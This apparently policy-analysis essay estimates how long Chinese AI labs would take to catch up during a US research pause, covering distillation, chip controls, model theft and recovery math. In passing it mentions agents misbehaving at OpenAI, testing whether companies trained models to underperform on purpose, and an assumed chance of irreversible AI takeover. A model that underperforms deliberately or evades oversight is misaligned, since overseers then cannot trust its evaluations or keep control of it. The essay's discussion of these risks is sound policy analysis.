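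Cheung (2026), in *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, examined Chinese academic and industry papers from 2024 to 2026 and concluded that distillation had become essential to the rise of Chinese models. Chinese developers mainly use it to copy step-by-step reasoning, the most expensive ability to develop and the one in which American labs have the clearest lead.

Toner disagrees about how important distillation is. She told the Senate in April that it clearly helps but is unlikely to be the main reason Chinese companies can follow so closely, and that several other factors matter at least as much. She called Chinese AI scientists "genuinely innovative" and thought it would be a mistake to make policy as if their advances rested on theft alone. CEPA's *America's AI Advantage Depends on Competition and Compute* makes a similar argument, citing DeepSeek's reliance on home-grown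 talent. DeepSeek's training method GRPO and its memory-saving design, which other developers adopted, support this view. Toner testified before Anthropic disclosed the Alibaba campaign, but it shows only that Chinese companies distill on a huge scale, which she already accepted.

Ryan Greenblatt estimated that Kimi K3's pretraining was eight months behind the frontier, and Mowshowitz guessed that the whole model was about six months behind. If these rough figures are right, learning from American outputs may have saved Moonshot a couple of months. *America First* suggests estimating how much of each new non-US model's ability depends on public American models, which would be very useful to know before a pause.

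Chinese labs' dependence on distillation, or training on other models' outputs, could become more serious once one of them took the lead. The Swedish article *Kina har blivit beroende av att kopiera amerikanska AI-modeller* (Stenlund, 2026) reports that experts think distillation narrows the gap but may keep China from reaching the frontier itself. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, has warned that using it may hurt China. According to Gradient Flow, a data and AI newsletter, labs that use distillation tend to neglect their own data production, which limits how capable their models can become.

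CNAS likewise finds that China has few companies that sell expert-written data and training tasks. A Chinese lab would need such data most after passing the Americans, because no better model would exist to produce it. But the lab would have had about a year to prepare, and China has plenty of experts to hire.

This evidence doesn't support a precise number, but a reasonable guess is that a quarter to a half of Chinese labs' speed depends on the US labs continuing to advance. That share would reflect the large combined effect of distillation, leaked methods and the example of American releases. The rest, at least half, would come from the Chinese labs' own work, as Toner's testimony suggests.

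### A simple model of the chase

That guess can be turned into a waiting time. Let *L* be the lag in months and *d* the share of the follower's speed that depends on a moving leader. Before the pause, the follower improves as fast as the frontier. When the leader stops, the follower loses the share *d* and continues at 1 − *d* of its old speed. It reaches the leader's level after

*L* / (1 − *d*)

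months. With a lag of six months and a *d* of 0.5, that takes 12 months.

This formula assumes that the help stops completely on the first day. If the frozen models help as much as improving ones would until the follower matches them, the follower catches up in *L* months, or six in the example. Only progress beyond that point slows down, so another six months' worth takes 6 / (1 − *d*), or 12 months.

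The truth is probably in between, because a teacher is less useful to a student who knows almost as much. If the help shrinks in proportion to the remaining gap, catching up takes

(*L* / *d*) × ln(1 / (1 − *d*))

months, or 8.3 in the example. The table gives the results in months for a six-month lag.

| *d* | Catching up, if frozen models help fully | Catching up, if their help fades | Catching up, if all help stops at once | Six months' worth of progress beyond |
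|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.25 | 6 | 6.9 | 8 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 8.3 | 12 | 12 |
| 0.75 | 6 | 11.1 | 24 | 24 |

A follower technically passes the frontier as soon as it releases a slightly better model, which could happen within weeks of catching up. The last column better measures whether it can carry the frontier forward. Unless *d* is very small, this stage takes longer than one would expect from the lag, even if the frozen models help throughout.

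The table also shows why access to the paused models matters. With a *d* of 0.5, cutting off all the help at once instead of letting it fade would delay a Chinese lab by almost four months. American companies can't recall ideas they have already published, but they can make distillation much harder. tilmanr and Schaeffer single out distillation because its influence is plausibly large and relatively fixable.

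Unreleased American models would lengthen the wait. If they add two months, the lag is eight months. With a *d* of 0.5, catching up then takes eight months with full help, 11 if the help fades and 16 if it stops at once. The estimate of about a year comes from the middle of this range.

### If the leader only slows down

Suppose the leader keeps a fraction *p* of its speed. Its new models and ideas still help the follower, but they arrive more slowly, so the follower's speed is 1 − *d* + *dp*. Subtracting the leader's speed, *p*, gives the rate at which the gap closes, which simplifies to (1 − *d*)(1 − *p*). The follower therefore catches up after

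*L* / ((1 − *d*)(1 − *p*))

months. If the leader runs at half speed, a lag of six months and a *d* of 0.5 give 24 months. A fully independent follower would need only 12.

One proposal allows a rough estimate of *p*. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) want AI companies to publish audited accounts of how they use their chips, and then to limit research on more capable models to a fixed share of them. They estimate that a 15% limit from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster, by about a year.

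The company in their example uses 64% of its computing power for such research, so a 15% limit would cut that amount by more than three-quarters. By Parrack's estimate of how research speed depends on computing power, the company would keep a little under half its speed, and a Chinese lab would need about 23 months to catch up. That estimate may not hold for cuts this deep, but it suggests that a substantial slowdown could last nearly two years before China caught up.

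### What the published forecasts imply

The forecast closest to this question is AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026), which puts the American lead at four to eight months and estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if the US halted. It argues that much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered. It concludes that a unilateral US slowdown could provide at most a year or so of extra time, whereas an international agreement could provide years or even decades.

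If all American help stopped at once, a 12-month wait would require *d* to be about 0.33 for an eight-month lead, 0.5 for a six-month lead and 0.67 for a four-month lead. If the help faded gradually, *d* would have to be about 0.6, 0.8 and 0.94 respectively. A value of 0.94 is hard to believe because it would mean Chinese labs could barely advance on their own. The 12-month estimate is easier to accept if the true lead is near the upper end of the range, perhaps because of unreleased models.

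*AI 2027*, an older scenario from the same group, has a shorter lag, with China three to six months behind through 2028 even though the US has five times as much computing power. AI Futures Project explains that the scenario's Chinese government pools computing power equal to 10% of the world's total in a single project, while the leading American company has 15–20%, and that research secrets leak easily in both directions.

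As StanislavKrym points out in his reply to Abu Baker, the scenario has China six months behind in mid-2026. China comes within two months only after stealing an American model. The six-month figure has held up well, but the two-month figure reflects theft and is weak evidence of how fast Chinese labs improve. The American labs in the scenario are also racing, so its lag gives a value for *L* but not for *d*.

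Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) considers what would happen if the US tightened its chip controls and stopped distillation. Anthropic thinks this might give the US a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. In the opposite scenario, the US does nothing, and Chinese companies catch up or even overtake it.

Anthropic doesn't say how much the measures it recommends would slow Chinese labs, but its numbers allow a rough estimate. If the lag was six months in mid-2026 and the measures worked for two years, Chinese labs would have to lose 25% of their speed for the lag to reach 12 months and 75% for it to reach 24. This range includes the effect of losing chips, so *d*, the share that depends on a moving leader, should be smaller. Anthropic would also benefit commercially from these measures.

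Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* draws the opposite conclusion from recent history. It estimates the gap at only two or three months, well below the lags that Epoch AI and CAISI measured, and notes that the gap shrank from 12–14 months while the US was tightening its chip controls. It also cites the popularity of Chinese models on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many models, but customers often choose those models for their low price. Still, the narrowing suggests that chip controls don't guarantee a growing lead.

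The table shows how long each lag would take to close after a complete stop, with a *d* of 0.5 and no further help.

| Source | What the US labs are doing | Lag in months | Months to catch up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asia Society | Racing | 2–3 | 4–6 |
| AI Futures Project, on *AI 2027* | Racing | 3–6 | 6–12 |
| AI Futures Project, August 2026 | Stopped | 4–8 | 8–16 (its own estimate is about 12) |
| StanislavKrym, on Kimi K3.1 Pro | Racing | 6 | 12 |
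| Epoch AI, average for 2023–2025 | Racing | 7 | 14 |
| Anthropic, for 2028 | Racing, with tighter US controls | 12–24 | 24–48 |

Other forecasts are about whether a Chinese lab could take the lead while the American labs continue at full speed. In January, the head of Alibaba's Qwen models gave them a "20% or less" chance of beating OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years, according to TheWhiteBox's *US China War Guide for 2026 Part Two*. State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* discusses a prediction that a Chinese lab would overtake the US on a major leaderboard, and describes it as possible but unresolved.

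Neither forecast applies to a pause. A Chinese executive might doubt that his company could overtake OpenAI while OpenAI kept developing new models, but still expect to overtake it during a pause. First place on a leaderboard could also reflect users' tastes or a lucky release date.

### Stolen models

These estimates all assume that Chinese labs would have to develop frontier models themselves. Anyone who stole a leading model's parameters would reach the frontier at once. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can steal it overnight.

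Attackers have already broken into AI companies. In 2023 a hacker read internal messages at OpenAI and took details of how it develops its technology, according to Toner. In April 2026 hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American labs. In July the security start-up Hacktron broke into OpenAI by taking over two employee accounts, according to *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* (Harjas, 2026). None of these attackers is known to have stolen a frontier model, but a government's hackers would have more time and money than a start-up.

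In the simple model, theft reduces *L* to zero and leaves *d* unchanged. With a *d* of 0.5 and no further help, a Chinese lab would normally need 24 months to get six months' worth of progress beyond the paused frontier, but 12 after a theft. The thief would also need enough chips to run the model for many users or researchers.

A stolen model would be a much greater loss if it could do AI research by itself. Harjas argues that American labs shouldn't build such a model until they can protect it, because losing it would erase the lead they need for safety work. AI Futures Project also thinks slowing down while quickly improving security might leave the US with a larger lead in the end.

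### AI that speeds up AI research

The formulas also use constant speeds, although AI is making research faster. A Chinese lab that matched the paused frontier would have AI research assistants about as good as the Americans had when they stopped. If those assistants doubled the lab's speed, that would offset a *d* of 0.5, and the lab would move beyond the frontier as fast as the Americans did before the pause.

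The acceleration could begin before then. MiniMax already says its M2.7 model helped with its own training, according to CNAS. Chinese labs can also use American models for research, as tilmanr and Schaeffer note, and could keep doing so during a pause that left those models on sale.

But AIs that do research need chips, both to run on and to test their ideas. In AI Futures Project's explanation of *AI 2027*, even a thousandfold increase in the number of excellent researchers makes progress only about 25 times as fast, because computing power for experiments becomes the limit. Chinese labs, which have less computing power, would reach that limit sooner than American ones. For the same reason, Anthropic expects the American advantage in computing power to become more important.

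An acceleration would therefore shorten the second stage, the progress beyond the paused frontier, more than the first. The size of the effect depends on when the pause begins. If American labs stopped at today's level, a Chinese lab that caught up would have useful assistants that still need human direction. If they stopped just after automating most of their research, a lab that caught up could move ahead very quickly, provided it had enough chips.

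### Looser or tighter chip controls

A pause on research would not change how many chips China can get, but the US government could. Moonshot fears that the time between its releases could double, which gives an idea of the possible effect if the November 2026 rule holds. If a Chinese lab lost half its speed because the leader had stopped, and losing access to chips halved its speed again, it would need 24 months to close a six-month lag. That is close to a worst case for China, since most other Chinese labs probably depend less on foreign data centers than Moonshot does.

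Looser controls would have the opposite effect, which could be very large over several years. In its explanation of *AI 2027*, AI Futures Project expects weak enforcement to leave the US with a slight lead in 2027 that shrinks to almost nothing by 2030. With strict enforcement, it expects a strong lead that lasts until 2035 or longer.

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, says the US could bargain with China over chip export controls or enforce them robustly, but that a course between the two is more likely than either. Bargaining matters most for a pause, because chips would be an obvious thing for Beijing to ask for in return for slowing down too. If China got the chips and then broke the agreement, it could catch up faster than any estimate based on its current supply suggests.

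## Whether the leader could speed up again

If a Chinese lab passed the American labs during a pause, the American labs could probably retake the lead within a year or so of restarting, as long as they still had several times its computing power. This weakens the objection's fifth premise, that a lost lead stays lost. The premise would still hold if China got enough chips, or if the Chinese lab could do something irreversible while it was ahead.

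### From more chips to faster research

Parrack makes the best case for recovery. He thinks the debate should be about the American lead in computing power, which he puts at about nine to one and considers worth several years. He argues that a pause uses up the few months by which American research is ahead but doesn't reduce the lead in computing power. Astral Codex Ten equates a tenfold advantage with only one to two years. RAND also argued in spring 2025 that chips were the real advantage, and expected Chinese models to match American ones that year. The Chinese models were still about seven months behind in December.

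Extra chips help a lab recover only if they make its research faster. Parrack estimates that a leading US lab's 3.5-fold chip advantage over its Chinese counterpart makes its research about 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally capable. The speedup is smaller than the chip advantage because researchers often need one experiment's result before they can design the next.

If a lab has *k* times its rival's computing power, its relative speed is roughly

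*r* = *k*^*a*

Parrack's figures give *a* = ln 1.9 / ln 3.5 ≈ 0.51, so speed grows with about the square root of computing power.

Suppose a US lab restarts level with its Chinese rival. Each month it makes as much progress as the rival would in 1.9 months, so it gains 0.9 months. At that rate, it takes 6 / 0.9 = 6.7 months to build a six-month lead. If the US lab restarts six months behind, it needs 6.7 months to catch up and another 6.7 months to restore its old six-month lead.

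The exponent is uncertain, and a lower one makes recovery much slower. The table shows how many months it takes to build a six-month lead, starting from no lead.

| Computing advantage | Possible situation | Exponent 0.5 | Exponent 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 times | Both countries pool all their chips | 3 | 6 |
| 3.5 times | One leading lab against its counterpart today | 7 | 13 |
| 2 times | The US sells China large numbers of chips | 14 | 26 |
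| 1.5 times | China pools its chips and the US does not | 27 | 46 |

If chips come to supply the researchers as well as the experiments, as Parrack expects, the exponent would rise and recovery would be quicker.

### Why the lead isn't growing already

In July Moonshot was improving almost as fast as OpenAI, though American labs should be pulling away if they really work 1.9 times as fast. Chinese labs most likely make up the difference by learning from American ones. Parrack's ratio implies that a Chinese lab on its own would move at 1/1.9, or 53%, of the American speed, so the other 47% would come from the United States. The evidence on distillation and leaked methods suggested a quarter to a half, which is consistent with 47%, though both figures are rough.

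Copying weakens one of Parrack's claims. He argues that a US lab could match a Chinese rival's research speed with 29% of its own chips, by his ratio, and use the rest for safety and security, and that it could even use twice the rival's research computing and extend its lead. But a Chinese lab that keeps learning from American work moves faster than its own chips alone would allow, so the American lead would shrink in both cases until the copying stopped.

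Once a Chinese lab took the lead, copying would help American labs instead. Epoch AI lists three ways for labs with few chips to keep up: improve algorithms and data faster than richer labs, replicate those labs' innovations, and use their models, for instance to generate training data. American labs could use all three, while a Chinese leader could rely only on the first. The American labs might therefore recover faster than the table suggests, unless the Chinese lab stopped publishing its models and methods.

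### Pooled chips, failed controls and accidents

Parrack considers three objections to his own argument, one of which is that China might pool its computing power while American companies keep theirs separate. In the *AI 2027* scenario, the leading American company has only 1.5 to 2 times the computing power of the pooled Chinese project. With that lead, recovery would take one to two years even at the higher exponent.

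Parrack's own figures give the United States a more comfortable margin. If China put half its computing power into AI research, he thinks each leading US lab could match that with a small fraction of its own. If one lab did so, the United States would have about 17 times as much computing power as China left for everything else. (If China's total is 1 and the American total is 9, matching China's half leaves 8.5, which is 17 times China's other half. If three US labs each matched it, the ratio would be 15.) Pooling its chips would also take China time, because they are spread over many sites and owners.

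A failure of export controls would be more serious, because the argument depends on chips. Astral Codex Ten cites projections by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, of the computing power each country would add in 2026. The United States would add 31 times as much as China without smuggling and 10 times as much with smuggling at its usual rate. If Nvidia could sell China its advanced chips, the ratio would fall to about 2. If the gap between individual labs narrowed as much, recovery would take 14 months instead of seven. But the US government has to approve legal sales, so it would know about them before any Chinese lab had trained a model on the chips, and it could end the slowdown then. It would have much less warning of smuggling.

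The last objection is that the US might lose its lead by accident, perhaps by misjudging how close China was. If the US kept its advantage in chips, it would need seven months to a year to catch up.

Racing can cause delays too. Parrack points out that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release set OpenAI back by weeks to months in 2026, and that it had to notify more than 100 organisations about misbehaving agents. He thinks the United States might therefore lose no speed by moving at a steadier pace. That is possible, but one company's bad year is weak evidence, and OpenAI stayed at the frontier despite it.

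### Could the labs still sprint?

The calculations assume that a lab can return to full speed at once. After a long pause, some of its best researchers would have left, and the cloud companies might have promised its future chips to someone else. Intel's history is discouraging, because the company fell even further behind TSMC in the generation after its delay. But Intel had no advantage in customers or equipment, whereas American labs would still have more chips than their rivals.

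A cap on research would do less damage than a complete stop. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company cuts research on more capable models from 64% of its computing power to 19% and raises the share that serves customers from 19% to 51%. It keeps its chips, its revenue and a working research team. To speed up again, it only has to move the chips back, although this would disappoint many customers. Returning to 64% would multiply its research computing by 3.4 and make research about 1.8 times as fast.

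AI Futures Project warns that computing power held back from capabilities research under an international agreement is "dry tinder", because AI could advance extremely fast if the agreement collapsed. Such a reserve would also let the US recover quickly after a slowdown of its own, but a sudden return to full speed could undo much of the safety gained.

### If the rival's AI starts improving itself

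The strongest reason to think a lost lead would be permanent is that the new leader's AI might speed up its research. Suppose a Chinese lab is six months ahead when it reaches a threshold at which AI doubles the pace of research. The US lab is still working at 1.9 times the Chinese lab's old speed, so it reaches the threshold 3.2 months later. By then the Chinese lab has made another 6.3 months of progress at its old pace. The US lab's speed then doubles too, to 3.8 times the Chinese lab's old speed, while the Chinese lab is working at twice its old speed. The US lab catches up after another 3.5 months.

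The total is 6.7 months, the same as without the threshold. The size of the boost makes no difference as long as AI of a given capability speeds up both labs by the same factor. Self-improvement also speeds up the lab that is behind, and the lab with more chips still wins. Under these assumptions, Chris Brose is wrong to claim that a country which falls behind in AI can never catch up.

The boost does matter in the meantime. In this example the Chinese lead briefly grows, and with a larger boost it would grow much more. If the Chinese lab could go from the threshold to superintelligence within six months, it would get there before the Americans caught up, and might be able to stop them from ever catching up.

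As an illustration, AI Futures Project uses a year and a half as the time it would take, at full speed, to get from AI that fully automates coding to AI that beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive work. That would be enough time for a seven-month recovery, but not a 27-month one.

### Slowing down to secure the lead

American labs could speed up again before being overtaken. In August, AI Futures Project proposed that the US slow down, alone if necessary, and accelerate again if Chinese dominance became imminent. To illustrate how much this might help, it supposed that a full-speed takeoff had a 75% chance of ending in an irreversible AI takeover, and that the US could reduce that chance to about 40% while staying ahead of China.

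In December Lifland proposed a stricter sequence. American labs should pause as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that they are serious, while the government tries hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. They should resume only if that fails and China seems determined to race, and then "as slowly as possible without losing to China". The US would meanwhile try to slow China down. Salib thinks it should also be ready to threaten throttling to encourage a mutual deal. Lifland doesn't expect resuming slowly to make the risk very small, because he thinks getting the risk that low would take many years and the American lead is much shorter.

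A slowdown could also make the lead more secure. AI Futures Project points out that American companies' security is far from good enough to keep out a hostile government, so China might steal superhuman AI right after they built it. If the companies slowed research while rushing to improve security, they might have a larger lead when it mattered.

Giving up some of the lead to improve security makes sense if it reduces the risk of theft enough. If the US is six months ahead and there is a 50% chance that China steals its best model, which would erase the lead, the expected lead is three months. If the US gives up six weeks to improve security, its lead falls to 4.5 months, but its expected lead is still more than three months if the chance of theft drops below a third. The 50% is only an assumption, but the trade looks good for any lab as easy to break into as OpenAI was in July.

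Labs could improve their security without slowing down, since most of their security staff don't train models. The reason to slow down is that their models might otherwise become worth stealing before their defences improve. Safety rules can also help with security. Astral Codex Ten notes that California's SB 53 makes large developers report how they protect unreleased models from theft, and that the chip tracking some safety advocates want would also make smuggling harder.

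### The case for maximum speed

Those who want to go faster also worry about safety. Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail*, an essay on superintelligence and national security, argues that every month of lead matters because a tight race is the greatest danger. If democracies and their rivals were level, both would abandon caution. A healthy lead would give the democracies room to make mistakes.

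Croucher (2026), in *Nvidia's China saga shows why America should sprint on AI*, applies this to the current race. He argues that AI is beginning to help build its successors, so the American advantage in computing could compound. He wants the US to build faster, guard its chips aggressively and use the wider lead to make time for safety. The evidence that AI is speeding up its own development is mixed. Croucher cites METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic, but also a finding by the Forecasting Research Institute that progress on public benchmarks has not clearly accelerated.

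Croucher and Parrack agree that chips are the main American advantage, but they disagree about when to use the lead for safety work. Croucher has a good reason to wait, because a month of that work should achieve more once researchers have better AI assistants and a clearer view of the danger. The AI Futures Project also thinks a slowdown is most valuable late in the process.

But waiting to slow down is risky. Croucher's plan works only if someone eventually does it, and a government that plans to slow down later may change its mind or fail to agree that the time has come. Moving fast in the meantime also brings dangerous models sooner. A faster-growing lead helps little if China can steal the models, and Croucher concedes that the lead compounds only while the US keeps its large advantage in resources.

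### What to watch, and when to restart

To restart in time, the US government would have to know how good China's unreleased models were. Anthropic's staff used a version of Claude Mythos Preview for more than a month before the company announced it, and a Chinese lab about to take the lead might keep its model secret for longer.

Suppose that American labs pause completely and China needs 12 months to catch up. Suppose also that China keeps each new model secret for two months, US testers need another month to assess it, and American labs need three months to train and release a new model of their own. To have that model ready when China catches up, the labs would have to restart in month nine. The latest test results would then describe China's position in month six, so the US would still appear to have half its lead. If the government waited until tests showed the two countries level,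 the new American model would arrive six months after China had caught up.

With better intelligence about its rivals, the leader could wait longer before speeding up again. Large data centers are hard to hide from satellites, as Epoch AI's study of Horinger showed. It is harder to tell from above whether existing chips have switched from serving customers to training one enormous model. RAND's "Freedom of Action" strategy, summarised by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 473*, calls for tools to track frontier AI and the computing power behind it at home and abroad. It also recommends emergency plans for the government.

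The government would also need to know how large the gap would be if American labs slowed, a question tilmanr and Schaeffer raise. It could find out by trying a short slowdown while cracking down on distillation. If Chinese labs kept their speed for several months, the US would know that it had less time than the estimated year.

At home, auditors would need access to the inside of the labs. Larsen and Dean propose that companies log every job their chips run, including the chip-hours, the model and the data. In a longer version of the proposal, they acknowledge that this basic method would fail against determined cheating, but think extra checks could keep the error to about 6%. AI Futures Project also proposes testing unreleased models, partly on private benchmarks, and checking whether companies had trained them to underperform. IFP proposes setting thresholds for the kinds of automated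 AI research likely to pose severe risks. A company that crossed one would have an incentive to shift resources to safety research or to spreading existing AI more widely.

Most of what the leader would need to speed up again has to exist before the slowdown starts. According to Parekh, the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days in June 2026, so it can halt and restore sales within weeks. Restarting research takes longer. AI Futures Project thinks the government could order a slowdown today with little preparation, but recommends agreeing on auditors' access in advance and piloting a rule that requires companies to reserve 5–20% of their computing power for safety research and publish the results.

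AI Futures Project is confident that aggressive pacing should begin by the time companies would rather lose all their human software engineers than stop using AI. Its members give median forecasts for that point ranging from 2027 to 2030, and they disagree about whether pacing should start sooner. An early slowdown is easier to reverse because AI at that stage couldn't turn a rival's lead of a few months into a decisive one. The later the slowdown begins, the more the US would depend on spotting a Chinese breakthrough within weeks.
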